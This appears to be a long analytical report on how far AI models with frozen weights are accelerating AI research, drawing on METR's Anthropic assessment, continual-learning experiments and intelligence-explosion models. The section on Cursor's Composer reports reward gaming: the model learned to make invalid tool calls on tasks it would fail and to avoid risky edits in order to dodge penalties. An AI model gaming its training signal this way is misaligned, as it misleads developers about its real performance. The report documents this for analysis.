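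Knowledge of a project's failed ideas falls in between. Half of it might still be useful, but the project may have ended or changed direction. If the project is still running, the successor can read its predecessor's log on the first day, which is quicker and more reliable than training the same facts into its weights.

A person who joins a project learns general skills along with lessons specific to that project, and can use a new general skill the next day. A model whose weights are frozen can apply a lesson that quickly only if the lesson can be put into words. If the sceptics are right that some skills require practice and weight changes, the model's successor gets those skills months later, and only if someone has built suitable training for them.

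### Would retraining block an intelligence explosion?

The delay might matter more once AI systems do all the research. If each software improvement had to wait for a training run, the length of those runs would limit the pace of progress. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* lists training time and limited computing power for experiments as the two major obstacles to such an explosion.

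Forethought's rough research note *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much retraining would slow progress, using a growth model in which AI systems speed up research while new improvements become harder to find. Its median estimate is that, after full automation, software must double in efficiency about five times before the pace of progress doubles. That number depends on the returns to research effort and could be as low as two or higher than ten.

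When each cycle includes retraining, a company also has to halve its training time to double the cycle's pace. One more doubling of software efficiency makes this possible, if the company uses the gain to train an equally capable model with half the computing power instead of a better model with the same amount. The pace then doubles after every six doublings of software efficiency instead of every five.

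A simplified calculation shows how retraining affects the schedule. Suppose each doubling of efficiency takes one month at first and, without retraining, the pace doubles after every five doublings. The first five take 5 months, the next five take 2.5, the next five 1.25, and so on. These times add up to 10 months, after which the calculation predicts infinite progress (in reality, some other limit would apply first). If retraining raises the number of doublings per stage to six, the total is 6 + 3 + 1.5 + ..., or 12 months, which is 20% longer. If the pace would otherwise double after every doubling of efficiency, retraining raises the number from one to two, so the explosion takes twice as long.

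Forethought also built a spreadsheet model that gives larger slowdowns. It starts when a company has just spent 100 days training a system that can do all AI research, and software is already improving about ten times as fast as in 2025. In the version with retraining, half the computing power goes to finding better algorithms and half to continually retraining the system. In the version without retraining, all of it goes to research and every discovery takes effect at once. The table gives the months until progress becomes infinite. The last row also assumes faster progress at the start.

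| Software doublings before the pace doubles | No retraining | Retraining, first run took 100 days | Retraining, first run took 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Part of the slowdown comes from giving research only half the computing power. The rest depends on how long training takes when the explosion begins. The 20% estimate assumes that companies gradually shorten their training runs as software improves, so the runs are already short by then. The spreadsheet assumes that full automation arrives before training runs have become any shorter.

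Events since the note came out somewhat support the gradual version. In March 2025, Forethought put the gap between frontier models at one to two years, but Anthropic's Fable releases in 2026 came less than three months apart. These releases may not all be new models trained from scratch, however. A reader of Transformer pointed out that developers can continue training an existing model and mix in older data to limit forgetting. If that works well enough, much of the retraining problem disappears, though companies will still have to start from scratch if important discoveries require a new kind of network.

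Both estimates also depend on splitting a training run across more chips to finish it sooner. Forethought warns that retraining could slow an explosion much more if this doesn't work. In the other direction, the 20% estimate assumes that research pauses during a training run, but it can continue. Neither estimate includes time for safety tests, which a company can't necessarily speed up by improving its algorithms.

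### Agents that rewrite their own research code

Some improvements need no retraining because they change the harness around a frozen model. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues tested how far this can go with a system called AIDE² (*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, 2026).

The system has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent running Google's Gemini 3 Flash tries, on a fixed budget, to improve programs in machine learning and related fields. In the outer loop, an agent running Claude Opus 4.7 proposes a rewrite of the research agent's code. The rewrite replaces the current version only if it gets a higher average score on data that the research agent never saw. The outer agent edits the new version in the next round.

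In eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the system accepted seven, which raised the score from 0.703 to 0.778. A research agent that the company Weco AI had developed over two years scored 0.749. In two further runs, the system accepted two and four rewrites.

The number of accepted rewrites is weak evidence, because scores vary by chance and the system always keeps the highest-scoring version. If all 100 versions had been equally good, about four of the rewrites would still have set a new record. The final agent also matched or outperformed the human-built one on four benchmarks that played no part in the selection, which is stronger evidence. One of these benchmarks was about weather forecasting, which was unlike any of the tasks used in the selection.

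The original agent always built on its best program so far. The final agent switches between five strategies, and every five steps it tries a different strategy on the best program. It also reads short summaries instead of the full history, which made its prompts about 7 to 50 times shorter. But one new rule, meant to avoid choosing programs that scored well by luck, never changed a choice in the tests on other benchmarks.

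For the improvement to compound, better research agents would also have to be better at improving research agents. Srikanth and colleagues tested this by putting an improved agent from halfway through the run in charge of the outer loop. Its average result after three runs of 50 steps was 0.780, compared with 0.782 for the human-built agent. With so few runs, the test can't show which agent is better at running the outer loop.

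The loop in AIDE² changed only the harness. The weights of Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 stayed the same throughout the eight days. A laboratory could use the improved agent in research on a successor model, but the experiment did not include that step. Every task in the loop also had an automatic score.

### Models that learn to build models

*Frontis-MA1* (2026) describes a model that stores research experience in its weights. The developers started with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion weights, and prepared 5,758 machine-learning tasks that a computer can score. They trained the model on these tasks to write a first program, improve a program, fix its errors and combine two programs. Training rewarded changes that led to good scores, so the results of past experiments affected how the model approached new ones.

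They tested it on MLE-Bench Lite, a set of old machine-learning competitions, with 12 hours and one consumer graphics chip per task. With the same search software, the model's medal rate rose from 39% before training to 61% after. With better software and general advice from earlier experiments, it reached 71%, more than GPT-5.5 achieved with OpenAI's own agent software. After training, the model also matched the best known result on 70% of a separate set of scientific tasks, up from 50%.

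What the model learned carried over to new tasks, as in Lin and colleagues' experiments. But people designed the training and ran it once. The trained model builds programs for competitions, and it did not help produce a better version of itself. The developers' definition of recursive self-improvement requires a sustained series in which each upgraded system improves the process that makes the next.

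*AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that trained language models directly. Each agent had one chip and ten hours to improve a raw model of 1.7 to 4 billion weights at tasks such as mathematics, coding and answering health questions. The raw models scored 7.5 on average, and the versions their makers had trained to follow instructions scored 51.1. An agent running GPT-5.4 with ordinary command-line tools raised the raw models' average to 23.2.

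Yu and colleagues then gave the agent written procedures and tools, based on the practice of human engineers, for checking data, starting training, evaluating a model and recording each attempt. The score rose to 26.9, so the agent closed about 45% of the gap between the raw models and the makers' versions, up from 36%. A weaker agent, running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, gained more, from 12.1 to 19.6. Know-how that people write down once can therefore help an agent without a new generation of models.

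Record-keeping mattered a great deal. When the agent lost its tools for logging and planning, the score on one of the four models fell from 32.6 to 24.1, and the agent completed 30 rounds of training and evaluation instead of 111.

These agents do step 3 of the loop on a small scale, using known methods. A leading company's model has far more than 4 billion weights, and its developers can't afford 111 attempts. The agents also fell well short of the makers' own versions, though the makers surely had more than ten hours and one chip.

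No published experiment completes the whole loop on a leading model. Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,250 papers and found that nearly all the systems improve against a fixed measure of success, with people checking the results. They also describe a problem called "scientific amnesia", in which an agent's behaviour improves from one research campaign to the next but the agent builds up no knowledge of method. AI companies may have gone further in unpublished work.

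### Updating the weights every few hours

A company can shorten the delay by making small updates often instead of waiting for a new generation. Cursor, which makes a code editor, does this with its coding model, Composer. According to *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, the company collects billions of tokens of user interactions, turns users' reactions into rewards, and adjusts all the model's weights. If the new version passes a set of tests, Cursor releases it. The cycle takes about five hours.

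The measured gains were modest. Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.3% more often, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.1%. The model also found ways to avoid bad scores. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, so the model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor corrected the rewards in both cases.

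An AI laboratory could train its research agents in the same way, and they would then learn general lessons within hours instead of months. But the method learns from large batches of feedback, because the signal from any one session is too noisy. Composer can therefore learn what thousands of users like, but is unlikely to learn why one researcher dropped an idea. Research also gives much slower feedback than code editing, where users typically react within an hour.

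To give a model local knowledge, a laboratory could freeze the model's existing weights and train only a small set of added ones, a technique called low-rank adaptation. Each project could have its own set. Transformer reports that this works for small updates but not for larger changes in skill.

### Had anyone solved continual learning by the end of 2026?

Sholto Douglas forecast that researchers would find a satisfying solution in 2026, but judging by public models, they had not done so by early December. Anthropic, his employer, was still selling models with a fixed cutoff of June. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026), published on 19 November, still described language models as frozen after training.

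Researchers gave Qwen3.5-27B access to its own weights, its marked answers to practice problems and a limited number of test runs, but blocked all ordinary training. The model looked for the cause of its mistakes and wrote new values for some of the weights. Its best edit raised its accuracy on 490 new mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Smaller models in the same family either changed nothing or broke themselves.

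The edit seems to have removed a fault more than it added knowledge. The original model often repeated itself until it ran out of space, in one case writing the same sentence 549 times, and the edited model did this less. Each session also started again from the original weights, so the edits did not build on each other. Daily Baltic's *AI model repairs weaker system by changing a fraction of its weights* (2026) reports that in a related experiment at MIT, GPT-6 Astra raised a small model's score on a mathematics test sixfold by changing 0.016% of its weights, but that this edit also corrected a fault and taught the model no new mathematics.

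Tests of continual learning in 2026 mostly measured how well agents used notes and context rather than how well they learned by updating their weights. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) found that simply keeping earlier work in the context window beat systems designed to manage memory, and that agents often failed to reuse what they had learned. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) gave agents with frozen weights 120 professional tasks, each with five levels that built on one another, and agents had to pass each level to reach the next. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the levels and finished 23.3% of the tasks.

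These low scores don't necessarily mean that the agent failed to learn. An agent with a constant 75% chance of passing each level it reached would pass about 46% of all levels and finish about 24% of the tasks, which is very close to the actual result. Measuring learning would require comparing agents on the later levels with and without their earlier experience.

Researchers disagree about how far away a solution is. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, and proposes an algorithm to cure it. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that Google's work on fast and slow layers probably just makes models forget a little less.

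To meet Liu's standard for human-level learning, a system would have to collect its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it is trying to solve, and add what it learns without overwriting what it knew. Cursor's updates come closest to meeting the first requirement, but people decide what counts as a reward. Douglas may have had a lower standard in mind, and Anthropic may have methods it hasn't released.

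## How much have frozen models sped up AI laboratories so far?

The best public estimate is that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as they had before, and that help from AI caused most of the change. It comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which relies heavily on evidence Anthropic did not allow METR to publish. AI companies report much larger increases in how much work their agents do, but a large increase in activity may lead to only a small increase in progress.

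### From activity to progress

Suppose the researcher in the data-filter project has agents that together work ten hours for each hour of hers, and they write eight times as much code as she used to. The company has enough chips to run four times as many experiments. She was already testing her most promising ideas, so the extra experiments succeed less often, and she finds only twice as many useful improvements. Better methods used to provide half of the improvement in the company's models, and larger training runs provided the other half. If the contribution from better methods doubles and the contribution from larger training runs stays the same, the models improve 1.5 times as fast.

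The published figures cover different stages of this process.

| Stage | Published figure | Source | Why it may overstate the gain in progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent activity | 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday | OpenAI | Time spent on failed attempts counts in full |
| Code | 8 times as much per engineer per day | Anthropic | More code is not the same as more research |
| Experiments | A record number per experimenter | OpenAI | The company also had more chips |
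| Output, as staff judge it | About 4 times as much | Anthropic | People misjudge how much AI helps them |
| Capability of new models | About 2 times the earlier rate of improvement | METR | Benchmarks favour tasks with clear answers |

These figures come from two companies and different months, so they don't show how much is lost between one stage and the next.

### What agents do at OpenAI

Until June 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for fewer total hours than its staff worked. By mid-August, they ran 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day, and one in ten used more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, those amounts come to more than $150,000 and $1.75 million. Udinmwen reports that the heaviest users were using $23,000 a day by November.

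This spending suggests that OpenAI finds the agents valuable, since it could use the same chips to serve customers or run more experiments. But researchers don't pay these bills themselves, so they have little reason to stop when an extra agent adds almost nothing.

In August, OpenAI researchers who ran experiments also ran more of them per person than in any month since the company began counting in January 2025. The number rose along with the use of coding agents, but the company's computing power had grown a lot too, which would have allowed more experiments even without agents.

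A total also does not distinguish more important experiments from less important ones. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on its strongest models, the Astra class, for security reasons. Over the next week, the chips devoted to Astra fell by 59% in the reinforcement-learning work that the company analysed. Other models used about 85% of the freed capacity, so total use hardly changed, even though experiments on the strongest models may matter most.

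OpenAI expects progress to increase less than these measures do. Its November report lists lines of code, experiments and OpenAI's own capability index as research outputs, but only the index measures how good the resulting models are.

### What engineers produce at Anthropic

The amount of code each Anthropic engineer added per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. In the second quarter of 2026, it was eight times the 2024 level. Anthropic says the increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because the measure counts the quantity of code and ignores its quality. Staff have no obvious reason to pad their code, since the company doesn't reward them for writing more lines. But a model may write more lines than a person would for the same job.

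Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated the effect of eight times as much code, assuming every line was as useful as before. In every economic model he tried, coding agents alone would more than double a researcher's output, though some of his colleagues disagree.

The estimated speedup depends on how important code is to research and how much of the new code is useful. In a standard formula, research output is C^a × W^(1−a), where C is the amount of useful code, W is all other work, and a is the importance of code. If C rises eightfold and W stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8^a, which is 2.8 if a is one half and 2 if a is one third. If only half of the code is useful by the old standard, C rises fourfold, and output rises by a factor of 1.6 if a is one third.

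Anthropic also polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026. The median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would without any AI. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research explained that this claim, taken literally, means the company would be just as well off with no AI assistance if all its technical employees worked four times as fast, including in meetings and when thinking. He considered that very unlikely.

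There are good reasons to distrust such surveys. METR criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and said that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers about AI's effects. In the METR (2025) trial that Patel cited against Amodei, AI slowed developers down without their noticing. Models have improved enormously since then, but people may still misjudge how much AI helps them.

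Even an accurate estimate of time saved can overstate how much useful work a company gained. Suppose an engineer has Claude make a chart in ten minutes, when making it herself would have taken a full day. She finished almost fifty times as fast, but if the chart wasn't worth a day of her time, the company gained less than a day of useful work. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked separately about speed and about the value of the work to a person's team. Anthropic tried to exclude work like this chart by asking only about projects that staff would have worked on anyway.

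### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR tried to measure the last stage directly by finding out whether Anthropic's models were improving faster. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

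The data Anthropic gave METR included scores for unreleased models and the date each model became available to most employees. This matters because a model can help with research months before its public release. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. METR therefore had to rely on Anthropic's own test results.

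METR concluded that, on well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade, Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. The team had some disagreements, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, quotes METR's comparison that Anthropic's benchmark progress over the past year matched that of the two years before.

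Readers can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR was free to state its main conclusions and to say when they depended on redacted evidence.

The hidden evidence may be stronger than what METR published, but it was not conclusive either. Much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

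### How a capability index works

The main published evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. A single benchmark can't track progress for long because all models fail it in its early years and pass it a few years later.

In one common way of building such an index, each model gets a capability C, and each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a steepness a. A computer then looks for the values that best fit all the known scores, using the formula

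score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. Suppose the slope a is 0.1 and two benchmarks have difficulties of 100 and 120. A model with a capability of 110 scores 73% on the easier one and 27% on the harder one. If a later model scores 92% and 62%, its capability must be about 125. Benchmarks that overlap in this way make it possible to compare a model from 2024 with one from 2026, even if the two were never tested on the same benchmark.

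Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast on AECI since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Their scores have recently risen by about 29 points a year, so the earlier rate was about 15.

That interval covers only the uncertainty within one analysis. When METR changed its methods, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Analysts must decide which models and benchmarks to include and where the old trend ends, and with only a few models a year, each decision can change the estimate a great deal.

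Another problem is that a small change in a very high score has a large effect on measured capability. In the example above, a model that moves from 50% to 51% on one benchmark gains 0.4 points of capability, while a model that moves from 98% to 99% gains 7 points, almost half a year of progress at the earlier rate. An index therefore needs a steady supply of harder tests. Kinniment and colleagues warn that capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, and Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic's most concrete task-based tests have begun to saturate, meaning that they no longer register improvement.

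The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the recent improvement look larger than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the other models would distort the scale and 1.9 would be closer to the truth. METR's published evidence doesn't show which is right.

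### A faster pace or a single jump?

A doubled rate of gain over one year could also come from a single large improvement. At the old rate, Anthropic's models would have gained about 15 points. If one model had added 14 more at once, the total would still be 29, but the next year's gain would be only about 15 again.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the scores of unreleased models rule out a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview with no other change of pace, because those scores kept climbing quickly after Mythos. He grants that someone who looked only at public models could argue for that pattern. The unreleased models' scores also raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, in Anthropic's documentation for a Haiku model, to 1.9.

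A mixture of the two is still possible. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, redraws METR's graph and finds that the data also fit a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate, or about 25 points a year. The post adds that a new model probably takes a while to affect research. If so, researchers using Mythos can't have caused the jump at Mythos itself, but they could have caused the faster pace afterwards.

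### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. Lorica adds that other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025. METR says it can confidently rule out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. Most of its other reasons are redacted, so outsiders can't judge how well they support the 80% figure.

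The effect of AI is hard to isolate because, while agents were taking over more work, AI companies were also hiring researchers, buying chips for experiments and improving their training data. The rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, is not enough to explain the change, because they appeared during the earlier period that METR used for comparison. But developers could have found better ways to train them after October 2025. The clearest test would be to have one group of researchers work without AI for a year and compare its progress with that of similar colleagues who use it, but no company is likely to do that.

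Changes in what is measured can also look like acceleration. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives an example from company revenue. The combined revenue of leading AI companies other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total increases, the total grows faster even if neither company's growth rate rises. A capability index could speed up for a similar reason if it came to depend more on subjects in which models were already improving quickly, such as mathematics and coding.

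The acceleration factor, the pace of progress with AI divided by the pace without it, is smaller than METR's headline figure. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the earlier pace. The acceleration factor is then 2/1.2, or about 1.7. The table repeats this calculation for METR's other estimates.

| Pace compared with the earlier period | Pace without AI, if AI caused 80% of the increase | Acceleration factor |
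|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.02 | 1.1 |
| 1.4 | 1.08 | 1.3 |
| 1.9 | 1.18 | 1.6 |
| 2.9 | 1.38 | 2.1 |

This assumes that models gave no help in the earlier period, although they gave some. It also assumes that people could have kept up the old pace on their own. If the easier improvements were running out, progress without AI would have slowed, and AI's contribution would be larger than the table shows.

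### People directed the work, and the models changed

METR's evidence is mostly about AI speeding up research that humans direct. People at Anthropic chose the research directions and decided what went into each large training run. Chan and Huamani report METR's understanding that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself. They also report that Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that it soon might. A doubling of pace under these conditions doesn't show that frozen models could do all of the research themselves.

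The study is even weaker evidence for a software intelligence explosion. Anthropic did not hold its computing hardware fixed during the year, so the study can't show what better software alone would achieve. One comparison between two periods also can't show whether faster progress leads to still faster progress.

Anthropic's staff also changed models during the year, moving from Claude Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview, several Fable models and others that the company never released. Each had fixed weights while in use, so AI research can speed up considerably without continual learning. But the study doesn't show how much any one of these models contributed. If Anthropic had kept Opus 4.5 for the whole year, the acceleration might have been much smaller.

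In February 2026, Amodei put the total speed-up from coding models at 15–20%, and Patel doubted it was even that large. If METR is right, the speed-up was several times larger by October. That would count against the view that frozen models would make little difference until they could learn on the job. Sceptics can reply that people supplied the memory and judgement that the models lacked, and nothing in METR's assessment contradicts this.

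### Anthropic's own threshold

An Anthropic policy defines a warning threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company reaches the threshold when its models improve, or it expects them to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and automation is a plausible cause of the speedup.

Anthropic said in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI had significantly sped up its research, but by less than a factor of two. A private version, which METR read, was less definite. According to Brinsa, it gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

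In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. By November, Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it might meet the threshold imminently.

A threshold of exactly 2 is more precise than the data allow, because the confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

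### Working back from progress to labour

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. She also argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers themselves by much more than two. Her calculation goes through the stages in reverse:

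1. Capabilities depend on training compute and on better methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of growth a year, making two in total. To reach four units while compute still contributes one, methods must contribute three, so they must improve three times as fast. If methods originally contributed twice as much as compute, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. To allow for uncertainty about the acceleration and its causes, Cotra uses a range of two to three.
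2. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that gives them equal weight, the pace of improvement is the square root of labour times computing power. If computing power stays on its old path, labour has to rise by the square of two to three, or four- to ninefold.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months, it takes even more labour to keep up the new pace, perhaps ten times as much as people would provide alone.

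Cotra compares having ten times the labour to a bubble in which every researcher experiences ten days for each day outside. This differs from having ten times as many people, who would get in each other's way.

The second step affects the answer most. If labour had a weight of one third instead of one half, the required increase would be the cube of two to three, or 8- to 27-fold. Cotra notes that her tenfold figure is close to informal reports from Anthropic's staff that internal models make them about 12 times as productive. These reports are weak support because they have the same problems as the earlier survey.

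Other estimates of how much labour a doubling requires differ widely. Redwood Research's guess of about fivefold falls within Cotra's four- to ninefold range. Anthropic's earlier figure of about fortyfold is far above that range, and above anything its staff say they have achieved. Either the fortyfold figure was much too high, or AI can't have caused most of the doubling.

### Why the result surprised some people

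Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. If Greenblatt meant the acceleration factor as defined here, his forecast matches only METR's lower estimates, including the one based on all developers' models. METR's findings did not surprise Mowshowitz, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing similar changes for months. METR's agreement with the two companies is valuable mainly because METR is an outside organisation, but it worked from Anthropic's data and interviews, so it is not a fully independent source.

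The most serious remaining doubt is whether progress on well-specified tasks carries over to ordinary research. Naam's comparison of benchmarks with work inside OpenAI and Google, and Epoch AI's tests on its own work, both described earlier, suggest it carries over only partly. Models may therefore be improving twice as fast at tasks with clear answers and more slowly at everything else. METR lists this possibility among its caveats.

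Some forecasters changed their minds anyway. In 2025, Patel gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz thinks such changes are in the right direction but that some people are overreacting. He puts the chance that AI can fully automate AI research by the end of 2027 at somewhat below one half, and questions whether forecasts should depend so heavily on the exact positions of a few points on Anthropic's graph.

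## Could frozen models drive a software intelligence explosion?

Frozen models could drive a software intelligence explosion, because the standard argument for one does not require models to learn while in use. It requires each software improvement to add more research capacity than the next one needs, without new chips. Published estimates disagree on whether this condition is met. The biggest doubts are whether AI can take over enough of the research and whether a fixed stock of chips can run enough experiments.

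### When progress speeds up and when it fizzles

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, imagine a company whose chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two papers, software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two researchers finish them in a month and a half. If each doubling keeps requiring 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, it takes three quarters as long, and the calculation gives infinite efficiency after eight months. But if the second doubling requires six papers and the third requires 18, those doublings take 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. Progress speeds up only if each doubling requires less than twice as much research as the last.

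Economists express the same idea with an equation. Let A be the level of software, measured so that doubling A lets the same chips do twice as much research. Let I be the research input, meaning the amount of useful research work done each month. Then, leaving out a constant,

growth rate of A = A^(−b) × I^a

The number b describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. The number a describes how much extra research helps. If a is 1, twice as much research makes software improve twice as fast, and if researchers duplicate each other's work, a is lower. The condition for an explosion follows in four steps:

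1. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Research input then grows in proportion to A.
2. Replacing I with A gives a growth rate of A^(−b) × A^a, which is A^(a − b).
3. If a is larger than b, the growth rate rises as software improves. If a is smaller, the growth rate falls.
4. Call a/b the returns to research effort, or r. Growth speeds up when r is above 1.

Roughly, r is the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done doubles. The table shows how long each doubling takes if a is 1 and the first doubling takes a month.

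| r | 2nd doubling | 5th doubling | 10th doubling | First ten together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.89 months | 0.63 months | 0.35 months | 6.3 months |
| 1.0 | 1 month | 1 month | 1 month | 10 months |
| 0.8 | 1.19 months | 2 months | 4.8 months | 24.6 months |

With r at 1.2, the calculation reaches infinity after about nine months. In reality, r would fall as software approached the limit of what the chips could do, but nobody knows how far away that limit is. With r at 0.8, there is no explosion, but software still improves more than a hundredfold in the first year. The hundredfold figure depends on the one-month starting point, which Eth and Davidson chose for illustration.

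### How large is r?

When software and research input both grow steadily, r equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research input, both measured on a logarithmic scale. Eth and Davidson collected estimates of r from several fields, most of them from Epoch AI.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
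| Reinforcement learning (data needed) | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Image recognition is the most relevant of these to current AI, and its 90% interval is 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI measured the research input by counting paper authors, which misses ideas borrowed from other fields. The figure for algorithms in general is much rougher. It is a typical efficiency gain of 28% a year divided by the 7% yearly growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees.

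Eth and Davidson then adjusted these numbers by judgement. They thought improvements made after the main training run might double r, and that new capabilities, which efficiency measures miss, might double it again. This gave a best guess of 1 to 4. They cut it to between 0.5 and 2 because the data come from years when researchers' computing power was growing, which it would not do in a software-only explosion. They put the chance of an explosion at 30–60%, assuming that AI could do all the research, hardware stayed fixed and society did not intervene.

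For language models, the answer depends on the estimate of algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, an institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, estimates a 16- to 60-fold annual fall for developers catching up to a level others have already reached. Catching up may be easier than advancing the frontier, so these rates are probably too high for a leading company working alone.

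The next table shows the values of r that these rates imply. One column is based only on research staff, which grew about 2.4-fold a year at leading companies. The other also includes computing power for experiments, assuming that total research input grew threefold a year.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | r, counting staff only | r, counting staff and computing power |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (small training runs) | 0.5 | 0.4 |
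| 3-fold (older standard estimate) | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 6-fold | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 10-fold (Epoch AI's 2026 best guess) | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| 60-fold (top catch-up estimate) | 4.7 | 3.7 |

Most of these values are above 1, but they describe companies whose computing power was growing. METR's finding that Anthropic's pace of progress roughly doubled has the same limitation, because Anthropic did not hold its hardware fixed.

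### When people still do part of the research

Suppose people supply a fixed input H and AI supplies an input M that grows in proportion to A. A common way to combine them is

I = H^(1−f) × M^f

Here f is the weight of AI's work. If every research task is equally important, f is the share of tasks that AI does. Since H is fixed, research input is proportional to A^f, and the growth rate of software is proportional to A^(af − b). That rate rises only if f × r is above 1. If r is 1.2, f must exceed about 0.83, and if r is 2, f must exceed 0.5. If r is 1 or below, even full automation is not enough.

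Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research work in August 2026. If f were 0.26, r would have to be above 3.8 for progress to sustain its own acceleration. This comparison is rough because Claude also contributed to work it didn't lead.

Near the threshold, each doubling takes almost as long as the last. If r is 1.2 and a is 1, each doubling takes about 2% longer than the last when f is 0.8, and about 5% less time when f is 0.9. A company near the threshold might therefore need many doublings to tell which side it was on.

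This formula assumes that enough AI labour can always make up for a shortage of human labour. If human direction has no substitute, Amdahl's law applies. If people must do 5% of the work, for example, research can become at most 20 times as fast. Suppose software doubled every six months before automation, and r is 1.2. With 20 times the research input, the next doubling takes nine days. But research input can't rise any further, and ideas keep getting harder to find, so each doubling takes almost 1.8 times as long as the last. The company gets six doublings in the first year instead of two, and the seventh takes almost ten months.

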